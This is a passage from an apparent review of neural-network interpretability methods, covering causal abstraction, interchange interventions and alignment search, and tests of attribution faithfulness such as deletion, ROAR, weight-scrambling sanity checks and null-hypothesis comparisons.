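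Shone and Dunlap found independent support for using neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), they looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B seemed to respond to unrelated prompts about password cracking and the Gospels, but it promoted the answer "John" in both cases. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they found that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

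VPD provides some evidence for Cammarata's position. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026), one of VPD's developers, expects features to overlap in the residual stream but not in the neurons of ordinary layers. Linsefors points out that VPD found fewer active parts in those layers than there were neurons, whereas one would expect more parts than neurons if the neurons held many overlapping mechanisms. But this count is reliable only if the decomposition is, and VPD's important parts don't yet account for all of the model's ability.

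These results concern neurons in ordinary layers, so they don't show that attention heads are equally clean. VPD's previous-word mechanism was spread over several heads, which suggests that heads may still need decomposing. The results also may not hold on unusual inputs. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), testingthewaters asks which texts Goodfire's conclusions rest on, and proposes testing the neuron descriptions on nonsense, jailbreaks and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. Descriptions that predict neurons well on ordinary text could fail on the inputs for which a safety team would need them.

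## Testing a stated algorithm against the network

Causal abstraction starts with a proposed algorithm, whereas decomposition methods first split a network into parts and then work out what the parts do. A researcher writes down an algorithm that the network might be using, with named intermediate variables, and specifies which part of the network holds each variable. The researcher then checks whether changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents this as a way to decide when a simple algorithm is a faithful interpretation of a network. The paper contrasts it with LIME, which gives the same explanation for any two models with the same outputs and so provides no information about the steps in between.

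### Swapping an intermediate value

The basic experiment is an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching that tests a prediction. The researcher patches activations from a source input into a run on a base input, using the algorithm to predict the resulting output.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it first computes S = x + y and then adds z. On the base input (1, 2, 3) it outputs 6. We overwrite the part that supposedly holds S with its activations from (4, 5, 6), where S is 9. Since z is still 3, the output should be 12. Other outputs suggest that the part holds something else:

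| What the part holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (2, 4, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the output depends on | 6 | 6 |
| x | 9 | 7 |
| y | 9 | 8 |
| z | 9 | 10 |
| x + y | 12 | 9 |
| x + z | 12 | 11 |
| y + z | 12 | 12 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 13 |

With the first source, an output of 12 fits three hypotheses. The second source changes the three numbers by different amounts, so each row of the table has a different output. An output that isn't in the table would suggest that the part holds a mixture, or that the swap put the network into a state it never normally reaches. An output of 6 could also mean that the network has a second copy of S elsewhere.

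A failed swap is evidence against the pairing of a variable with a part of the network, but not necessarily against the algorithm. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges that researchers who test the wrong pairings might miss causal structure that exists.

A successful swap is also ambiguous, because if the part holds x and y separately and the network adds them later, swapping both has the same effect as swapping their sum. For example, *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) reports a perfect match for a variable recording whether one word entails another, as "poodle" entails "dog". On closer inspection, the representation could be broken down into representations of the words' identities.

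*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) applies the addition test to a GPT-2 small model trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10. At each layer, the paper compares five hypotheses: the model has added nothing yet, it has added one of the three possible pairs, or it has added all three numbers.

### The accuracy score

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree:

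accuracy = swaps with matching outputs / swaps tried

Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to decide whether two pairs of shapes are either both equal or both unequal. With three shapes there are 81 inputs, so swapping one variable gives 6,561 combinations of base and source, and swapping two variables, each from its own source, gives 531,441. The network matched the algorithm on all of them. In larger networks, researchers can test only a sample of the combinations.

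Swaps can also distinguish programs A and B, although both always calculate the same delivered power. The network 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) has only one hidden neuron, so any intermediate variable must be in that neuron. Program A's intermediate variable is the total supply, while program B's is the shortfall left by the main generator alone. The four on-off settings make 16 pairs of base and source, and program A correctly predicts the network's output for all of them.

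Program B is right for only 12. With base (1, 0) and source (0, 1), it uses the shortfall of 1 from the source, but the backup is off in the base, so the program predicts no power. The network outputs 1 because its neuron has already combined both generators.

So the wrong program scores 75%, partly because many swaps change nothing. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), an early paper on the method, focuses on pairs where the swap changes the output. That leaves six pairs here, and program B is right for three of them.

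Even program A, which scores perfectly, is wrong about what the neuron holds. The neuron is 0 when the total supply is 1 and also when it is 2, so its value doesn't determine the total. The strict definition of causal abstraction excludes this case because it requires each activation pattern to correspond to a single value of the variable. The neuron holds the combined shortfall, max(0, 1 − x1 − x2), and an algorithm with that variable passes both tests.

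### Causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention usually tests one or two variables at a time. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a test of the whole hypothesis at once, based on the idea that a hypothesis determines which activations one can replace without changing the network's behaviour. Working back from the output, the procedure makes two kinds of replacement:

- Parts that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant get their activations from random inputs.
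- A part that supposedly holds a variable gets its activations from a random input on which that variable has the same value.

On (1, 2, 3), for example, the part for S could get its activations from (2, 1, 8), because S is 3 on both. The output should stay at 6. If the part really held x + y + z, the output would rise to 11. The score is the share of the network's performance that remains after all the replacements.

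Geiger and colleagues point out that scrubbing uses the algorithm only to choose the replacements and never intervenes on it. Scrubbing therefore doesn't show that changing S in the algorithm corresponds to changing S in the network. A hypothesis can also pass without ruling anything out. If the "algorithm" is the network itself, every replacement must have the same activations as the original, so the behaviour can't change. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that any circuit is an interpretation of itself, though not a very useful one.

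### Searching for the variable

Because a network may spread a variable over many neurons, distributed alignment search looks for it along new axes:

1. Choose a layer and the number of coordinates the variable may occupy.
2. Rotate the layer's activations on the base and source inputs.
3. Replace the chosen coordinates of the base with those of the source.
4. Rotate back and run the remaining layers.
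5. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent until the outputs match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible. The network's own weights stay fixed.

Suppose a layer of the adding network has two neurons, a = S + z and b = S − z, and the network outputs a. On (1, 2, 3), a is 6 and b is 0. On (4, 5, 6), a is 15 and b is 3. If we run the network on (1, 2, 3) but replace a with its value from (4, 5, 6), the output is 15. If we replace only b, the output stays at 6. Replacing S alone should give 12, so neither neuron seems to hold S. But (a + b)/2 is S, and (a − b)/2 is z. Replacing the first of these while keeping the second gives S = 9 and z = 3, and the output is 12.

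The search assumes that a linear map connects activations to variables. This is an assumption about how the network stores information, and it does not replace the network's computation with a linear function. After every swap, the network runs with all its nonlinear steps, and the swap can be as large as the inputs allow. If the network stores a variable nonlinearly, the search may fail to find it, but the score still comes from the network's actual outputs.

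The researcher also has to supply the algorithm. Méloux and colleagues observe that no systematic method exists for choosing which candidates to test.

### If the map can be anything

Geiger and colleagues worry that it is too restrictive to assume linear maps, and their theory allows any reversible one. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this freedom makes the test uninformative. Their theorem has five assumptions:

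- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

Under these conditions, any algorithm that solves the task matches the network perfectly under some reversible map, as long as the swapped values come from real inputs. Roughly, if a layer keeps all inputs distinct, a complex enough map can itself recover the input from the activations and compute the algorithm's variables. After a swap, it can set the activations to values that produce the output the algorithm predicts.

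The second assumption matters most here. The generator network violates it because its neuron is 0 on three of the four on-off settings, so no map can align program B with the network. With base (1, 0), program B gives different outputs for sources (1, 0) and (0, 1), but both sources leave the neuron in the same state. Large networks are less likely to merge inputs like this. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers almost surely keep inputs distinct before training.

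Their experiments suggest that such maps can also be learned in practice. They replaced the rotation in distributed alignment search with a reversible neural network and tested it on a small network trained for a version of the equality task. With rotations, accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the variables are easier to find in earlier layers. With the nonlinear map, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer.

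The same approach reached over 80% on a small network with random weights. On untrained language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, it reached 100% for an indirect-object algorithm whose variable records whether two names recur in the same or reverse order. These models could not do the task at all, and the theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it does not cover the language-model results.

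One algorithm, which copies the first item and then computes the answer in one step, failed with every map tried on the small network, scoring around 50%. After further experiments, Sutter and colleagues attributed this to the limited size of their nonlinear map, since the layers did seem to contain the information. The low score is therefore poor evidence that the network doesn't implement the algorithm.

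Researchers had a similar argument over probes, which are classifiers trained to read a variable from a network's activations. A powerful probe may learn to compute the variable itself instead of finding it in the activations. According to Sutter and colleagues, researchers never agreed on how to weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity.

### Several explanations for one network

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that even a perfect score, meaning exact agreement under interventions, does not determine where the network represents each variable. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, assigns each variable a separate block of the network.

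Méloux and colleagues used separate groups of neurons and still found many explanations. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Starting from two candidate algorithms, they found 159 mappings with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm. Starting from circuits instead, they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each. Most of these explanations were incompatible. Restricting the map to something simple would not remove the problem, because they found these explanations without elaborate learned maps.

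XOR has only four basic inputs, so a wrong mapping has few chances to fail. Consistent with this, the number of explanations fell significantly when the same network had to compute several functions at once, up to about four functions. But the median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would help, since one extra neuron is a weak reason to dismiss a completely different algorithm.

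Uniqueness may not matter if an explanation lets us predict and control what the network does. This is reasonable for someone who wants to steer a model, because two incompatible explanations might both work, but it is less satisfactory for someone who wants to know which steps the network took.

### Restricting the map and testing new inputs

An obvious reply to Sutter and colleagues is to allow only linear maps, which they recommend when there is reason to believe the network stores the relevant variables linearly. In their largest language model, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model's ability improved, while the most complex map was near perfect throughout. They find this suggestive but cannot formally justify preferring linear maps. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model itself.

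*Parasite Features* (2026) tests the restriction and finds that it isn't enough. Even linear maps can combine causally unrelated features that together behave like a variable in the algorithm, and more flexible maps increase the risk. In one task, for example, a spurious pathway lets the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb is singular or plural. But simple rotations failed to recover meaningful representations in tasks that needed a more expressive map.

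The two-neuron layer above shows how a linear map can mislead. Its output is a, which is already the sum of all three numbers. Later layers never use b, so removing it would not change the network's ordinary outputs. Yet the rotation recovers S with perfect accuracy because b contains the information missing from a.

Another reply is to require the map to work on new kinds of input. Sutter and colleagues tried this on the indirect-object task by training the nonlinear map on one set of names and testing it on another, and its accuracy collapsed. This is good evidence that the map had memorised details of the names. An ordinary test set is too easy, because the maps for untrained networks had also succeeded on unseen examples of the same kind as the training data.

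New inputs would not expose the problem with the two neurons, however, because that map works for any three numbers. A better check is to hold b constant and repeat the swap. The network still adds correctly, but the swap now gives 10.5 instead of 12. *Parasite Features* similarly concludes that researchers should use more expressive maps when simple ones fail, but check rigorously whether the pathways they find are parasitic.

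## How faithfulness tests work and what they have found

An interchange test works because the stated algorithm predicts what each swap will do. A heat map makes no such prediction, so researchers must decide what its scores should predict before they can test it. Most have tested heat maps by deleting the features with high scores, retraining the network without those features, or scrambling the network's weights to see whether the map changes. A few have tested them on networks built to work in a known way.

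### Deletion and insertion

The deletion test removes an image's pixels in order of score, highest first, and records the probability of the original class after each step. If the probability falls steeply, the high-scoring pixels mattered to the network. The result is the area under the curve of these probabilities, so lower is better (*Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, 2020). The insertion test starts from an empty image and adds the pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better. Both tests come from the paper that introduced RISE.

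The two can disagree even on the generator example. Suppose the machine also has a lit warning lamp that has no effect on the power. The table shows the power after each step, with its average as a simple stand-in for the area.

| Ranking, highest first | Power as inputs are removed | Deletion (lower is better) | Power as inputs are added | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main, backup, lamp | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.75 |
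| Main, lamp, backup | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.75 |
| Lamp, main, backup | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.5 |

The deletion test heavily penalizes ranking the lamp between the generators, but the insertion test doesn't penalize it. Both tests also use only the order of the scores, so they can't show whether the main generator deserves all the credit or half of it.

#### The replacement decides the winner

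Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, ran the deletion test on more than 15 attribution methods, using one image classifier and over 2,000 photographs. They varied only what replaced the deleted pixels, such as zeros, average colours, noise or shuffled pixels. The methods' ranking changed so much that a researcher could pick a replacement to favour a particular method.

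They prove that this happens even for linear models. Suppose f = 4·x1 + x2 and the input is (1, 10). Replacing x1 with zero lowers the output by 4, and replacing x2 with zero lowers it by 10, so x2 should rank first. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, RISE and occlusion all rank it first. If the test instead adds noise of size r to each feature, the output changes by 4r through x1 and by only r through x2, so x1 should rank first, as it does under the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. Both rankings are correct, because the first measures the effect of removing a feature and the second measures the model's sensitivity to noise in it.

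Insertion gave a steadier ranking, but because of a flaw in the test. It starts with an empty picture, so about 80% of its score came from images far from anything in the training data. The score depends largely on how quickly each ranking makes the image recognisable to the network. Deletion gets most of its score in the early steps, while the image is still fairly normal.

A replacement should remove information without making the image strange, but the standard replacements that remove more information also make the image stranger. Generative infilling doesn't solve this because it can restore what the test removed, such as the snow a classifier uses to recognise a husky. Picard and colleagues instead generate a replacement image for each network, chosen so that the activations in the network's second-to-last layer are close to zero. These images balanced the two goals better than the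 standard replacements did.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a more expensive way to deal with strange images, called RemOve And Retrain (ROAR):

1. Score the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-scoring pixels in each image with the average colour.
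3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A larger fall in accuracy is better.

Retraining a network on altered images makes a big difference to its accuracy. In one experiment, a classifier was right on 76.7% of ImageNet photographs. Its accuracy fell to 0.5% when a random 90% of the pixels were replaced, but new networks trained on such images reached 63.5%. So more than four fifths of the fall came from the unfamiliar look of the images, and the rest came from missing information.

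By this test, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop did no better than random scores. Guided Backprop is a version of the gradient that discards negative values at every ReLU during the backward pass. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of the image, didn't help either. Two variants of SmoothGrad, one that squares the gradients before averaging and one that takes their variance, did far better than random. On a smaller dataset, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) used Integrated Gradients, Guided Backprop or DeepSHAP (a fast approximation of SHAP) to select which pixels to remove, and found that accuracy held up until 70% of the pixels were gone.

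#### A different network

ROAR measures the accuracy of a retrained network, not the network being explained. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. *GANMEX* (2020) describes the result as mainly an indicator of whether a method finds the dataset's key features.

Suppose the two generators always run together in the training data, and the original network uses only the main one's setting. An explanation that gives the main generator all the credit is then correct. But if ROAR removes that setting, the new network learns to use the backup's, and accuracy stays the same. Accuracy also stays the same when ROAR tests an explanation that wrongly credits the backup. Hooker and colleagues reply that removing more and more features will expose redundancy, because accuracy drops sharply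 when the last copy is removed. That would show that the two settings carry the same information, but not which one the original network used.

The opposite error is also possible. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of removing random pixels from photographs of birds. With half the pixels gone, retrained networks classified 71% of photographs correctly if the missing pixels were scattered and 28% if they formed one rectangle. Neither pattern contains any information about a network, so the difference in ROAR scores came from the shape of the removed area.

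Real heat maps benefit from this too. Blurring a map improved its average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 under ROAD, a variant designed to reduce such distortions. Song and colleagues point out that blurring can't add information about the network, because it uses only the map. But averaging noisy measurements adds no information either, and the average is often closer to the truth, so some of the blurred maps may have been better guides. The random rectangles are stronger evidence. They also make the success of the squared and variance versions of SmoothGrad harder to interpret, because those two methods tended to remove whole objects, as Hooker and colleagues noticed.

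### Scrambling the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues used a simpler requirement. If a heat map reflects what a network has learned, it should change when the network loses that learning. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In a second check, they trained networks on shuffled labels.

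Gradient maps changed when the network was scrambled, as did maps from Grad-CAM, which uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer. Guided Backprop's maps stayed the same however much of the network was scrambled, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. Integrated Gradients' scores soon lost all correlation with the originals when their signs were taken into account, but a person looking at the map could still make out the bird in the photograph. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) later found that all the methods it tried that leave the gradient unmodified were sensitive to scrambling.

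#### Two replies

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that whether Guided Backprop passes the sanity check depends on the task. When an image contains only a handwritten digit, a trained network and a random one may both respond to the digit, so similar maps would be correct. They added random shapes to some of the digits and trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the shape. Guided Backprop highlighted the right object for each network, and its maps differed clearly from those for a random network. The plain gradient did equally well.

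So Guided Backprop can reflect what a network has learned, at least on some tasks. This is of limited use to someone with a new network, who usually doesn't know whether its task is one of them. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a method has to depend on the network, but suspect that the check is too weak a basis for choosing between methods.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) argues against using the check to rank explanation methods. The first reason is that the check gives noisy maps high scores. A map of random numbers scores extremely well because it looks completely different each time it is generated. Gradient maps are noisy, which may explain part of their success.

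Their second reason is that scrambling the upper layers leaves much of the computation intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers can't either, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after scrambling. Many image classifiers also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. In one such network, the outputs after scrambling a layer were still clearly correlated with the original outputs.

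Binder and colleagues also found that Guided Backprop and several versions of LRP, which do badly on the scrambling check, clearly beat gradient methods at predicting the effect of covering parts of an image. Their objection to ranking methods by the scrambling check seems right, but it doesn't explain Guided Backprop's failure, because its maps stayed the same even when Adebayo and colleagues had scrambled every layer, leaving no trained lower layers to account for the similarity. The covering test is easy to pass on photographs of a single object, because a map that only outlines the object will do well whether or not it depends on the predicted class.

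### Dead salmon and null hypotheses

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" related to human emotions. This happened because the analysis did not correct for the large number of comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from neural networks. Heat maps, probes, sparse autoencoders, circuits and causal abstraction have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

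The paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against an explicit null hypothesis, such as "a random network would give an equally good result". To do this, a researcher applies the same method to B random versions of the network and calculates

p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If 4 of 100 random versions match the real network's score, p is 5/101, or about 0.05. With 20 versions, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 can be enough to reject the null hypothesis at the usual 5% level.

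Probes trained on any layer of the language model BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing, but their results were not statistically distinguishable from those of probes trained on random versions of BERT. When probes were trained to identify parts of speech, only the middle layers gave results that were distinguishable from those of the random versions.

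In the clearest case, researchers had found that they could read the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's activations. In Pythia-160M, a small model, a probe on the token embeddings (the lists of numbers that enter the first layer) already had an R² of about 0.45. Adding random layers on top reduced this to about 0.38, and the trained layers did significantly better than the random ones. The trained layers therefore contribute something, but much of the geographic information was already in the embeddings. If researchers had compared the result only with guessing, they would have attributed all of that information to the trained layers.

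The test takes little computation because it requires no retraining. It is also a low bar, as the paper acknowledges, because an explanation can beat every random network and still be one of several that fit the real one equally well.

### Several circuits can pass the same test

The usual test of a circuit is to ablate everything outside it and check that the output stays the same. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example in which this test can't determine the right answer. The generators match that example exactly if a single switch turns both on or off together. Circuits containing only the main generator, only the backup, or both then all pass the test, because each gives the right power for both positions of the switch.

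Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves two candidates, and no general preference for simplicity favors either one, because the generators are interchangeable. The paper therefore tests each circuit further by setting one component directly and comparing the predicted output with the real one. A component outside the circuit counts as permanently off, so setting it doesn't change the prediction.

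| Intervention | Real power | Main only | Backup only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch on, main held off | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Switch off, main held on | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Switch on, backup held off | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Switch off, backup held on | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both generators predicts every result. In a large network, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits, so a perfect score on the usual test doesn't show how many other circuits would also have passed.

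### Networks with known answers

These difficulties would shrink if researchers knew the right explanation in advance. They can train a network on data that follow a planted rule, but the network may learn a different rule. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images whose labels depended on objects both in the centre and at the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge, so an explanation method that correctly ignored the centre would have looked wrong when judged against the planted rule.

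They therefore set the weights by hand. One of their networks, with 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters, identifies which of several colours covers the most pixels. To recognise a colour, separate detectors check for the right amounts of red, green and blue. Another neuron adds the three results, subtracts 2 and applies a ReLU, so it outputs 1 only if all three match. Later layers count the matches, so every pixel of the target colour raises that colour's probability by the same amount, and pixels of the competing colours lower it.

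DeepSHAP found the right pixels but often got the signs wrong, giving positive scores to some pixels and negative scores to their neighbours even when the colours were similar. Zhang and colleagues also added channels that react unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, to imitate how a trained network behaves on off-distribution inputs. With these channels active, ordinary perturbation tests no longer reliably showed which methods were faithful. This is better evidence against such tests than a disagreement between two of them, because the right answer is known.

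Attribution methods are presented as working on networks in general, so a single failure on a hand-built network refutes that claim. A success tells us less about ordinary networks, since trained networks may be organised quite differently. Known answers are also clearest when the parts add up, as pixels do in a count. A planted rule can show that a method wrongly credits the warning lamp, but it can't determine how to divide a joint effect such as that of the two generators.

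#### A planted gene network

*Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* used a larger planted rule. The researchers simulated cells with 128 genes that regulate each other in a known way, trained a model to predict the effect of altering one gene, and used LRP to trace each prediction back to that gene's normal activity. The resulting scores identified direct links between genes modestly but significantly better than chance. They did not show whether one gene raises or lowers another's activity.

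It is unclear whether LRP or the model is the source of this problem. Averaged over all genes, the model's error was larger than the error from always predicting the average response (0.86 compared with 0.61). The model may never have learned the signs, in which case omitting them from the LRP explanation was correct.

The conclusion also depended on the null hypothesis. In one test, the researchers treated only a few of the links as known, since a biologist might know only a few. LRP found these links more often than random choices of target would have. But its choices matched the real network no better than they matched rewired versions in which every gene kept its number of links. LRP had apparently identified the genes that respond most to each alteration, but not which of them the altered gene controls directly.

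### SHAP and steering

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, asked whether attribution can identify the sparse-autoencoder features that influence a language model. They trained probes on the autoencoder features in one layer of GPT-2 Small to predict whether a film review was positive, and used SHAP to score each feature's contribution to the prediction. They then steered the model by increasing one feature at a time and measured how much the logit for "wonderful" rose relative to that for "awful". The table gives the correlation between the SHAP scores and the measured effects for 116 features. Asterisks mark correlations that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

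| Scores | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| SHAP, small neural network as probe | 0.28* | −0.16 |
| Integrated Gradients, same neural network | 0.28* | −0.05 |
| Weights of the linear probe | 0.10 | 0.41* |

SHAP weakly indicated which features had large effects, but gave no indication of whether they made the model's output more positive or more negative. Yet SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input agreed with each other fairly well, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them predicts the effect of an intervention.

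The SHAP scores were exact for the linear probe. But SHAP explained the probe, while steering changed GPT-2, and a probe can rely on a feature that the language model hardly uses. The study shows that an accurate explanation of a probe can be a poor guide to the underlying model.

Averaging the SHAP scores over sentences probably explains much of their failure to predict direction. For a linear probe, a feature's SHAP score is its weight times the difference between its activation and its average activation in a reference sample. The activation is above that average in some sentences and below it in others, so over many similar sentences the scores nearly cancel, and the sign of their average is largely due to chance. The weight has the same sign for every sentence, which would explain why it predicted direction best. Scores for individual sentences predicted direction better than averaged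 scores, but their correlations were still only 0.09 to 0.14.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested attribution on sentences they had edited, so they knew what had changed. Attribution identified the affected features much better when they added emotion than when they removed it. It scored 0.79 when they added a clause expressing a feeling to a neutral sentence, but 0.52 when they deleted the only emotional word in a sentence, on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

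### Testing the tests

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed from psychology the idea that a questionnaire must give consistent results before anyone asks whether it measures the right thing. Using one small image classifier, they ran several faithfulness tests on four attribution methods and an edge detector.

In tests that deleted the highest-scoring pixels first, gradient times input did best if the replacement was the average colour, and SHAP did best if it was a random colour. In tests that deleted the lowest-scoring pixels first, the order reversed, with gradient times input last and the edge detector among the best. The edge detector never uses the network, so it can't be faithful to it. It did well because it gives low scores to flat areas, and painting a flat area with the average colour removes little that the classifier needs.

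The tests were also inconsistent from one image to the next. Tomsett and colleagues measured whether a test ranks the methods in the same order on every image, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable, and the highest value here was 0.48. A method with the best average can therefore easily be a bad choice for a particular image. Different tests also barely agreed with each other. One test replaces single pixels, and another deletes pixels starting with the highest-scoring. The correlation between them ranged from 0.00 for SHAP to 0.34 for the plain gradient.

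Tomsett and colleagues studied a single classifier and say their results show that such tests can be unreliable, not that they always are. Picard and colleagues have since found the same sensitivity to the replacement in much larger classifiers. Some disagreement between measures is also legitimate, since Shanklin and colleagues proved that different measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders without any measurement error.

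### Why removal tests favour removal methods

The test that replaces single pixels has a more basic problem. It compares each pixel's score with the drop in output when that pixel is replaced, and single-pixel occlusion defines the score as exactly that drop. If both use the same replacement, occlusion gets a perfect correlation whenever the drops vary at all. This holds even if the network reacts absurdly to replaced pixels, so the test can't reveal errors it shares with the method being tested.

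The deletion test has the same bias in a milder form. For linear models, occlusion is optimal when the test replaces pixels with zero, and the plain gradient is optimal when it adds noise, because each method measures the kind of change the test applies. The same is true of infidelity.

This circularity is harmless when the question is about the removal itself. A loan applicant who asks what would happen if one entry in the record were corrected should get the measured effect of that correction. Similarly, attribution patching is meant only to estimate the result of a real patch. But a high score on a removal test does not by itself show that a method describes the network's computation in general. To support that claim, the explanation would have to predict the results of interventions unlike the ones used to build it, or match a planted answer.

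### Comparisons that hold across tests

| Method | When the weights are scrambled | Removal with retraining | Covering parts of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | No better than random | Worse than Guided Backprop and LRP |
| Integrated Gradients | Signs change, outlines remain | No better than random | Worse than Guided Backprop and LRP |
| Guided Backprop | Map stays the same, except on some tasks | No better than random | Better than the gradient |
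| LRP | Map changes less than the gradient's | Not in Hooker and colleagues' tests | Better than the gradient |

No method in the table does well throughout. The most widely supported result is that LRP beats gradient times input and Integrated Gradients at identifying the features whose removal lowers the output most. Binder and colleagues found this for image classifiers, Achtibat and colleagues for a vision transformer and a language model, and the single-cell study for models of gene activity. But all of these tests removed features without retraining the model, and the results of such tests can depend on the order of removal. Tomsett and colleagues found that deep Taylor decomposition, a close relative of LRP, scored well below gradient times input with one order and well above it with the reverse.

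Comparisons between estimates of patching effects are more reliable, because each estimate can be checked against the effect of actually running the patch. Sampling the slope at several points usually gave more accurate estimates than the plain gradient, as did RelP's adjusted slopes, but most corrections still left large errors on factual recall.

The tests are much less useful for comparing more distant families of methods. Deletion, insertion and ROAR all need a ranking of features, which a counterfactual or a sufficient set doesn't provide. The test for circuits can't be applied to a heat map of the input because it needs a set of components. None of these tests can score both a Shapley value and a counterfactual, so a researcher choosing between them has to decide which question to answer.
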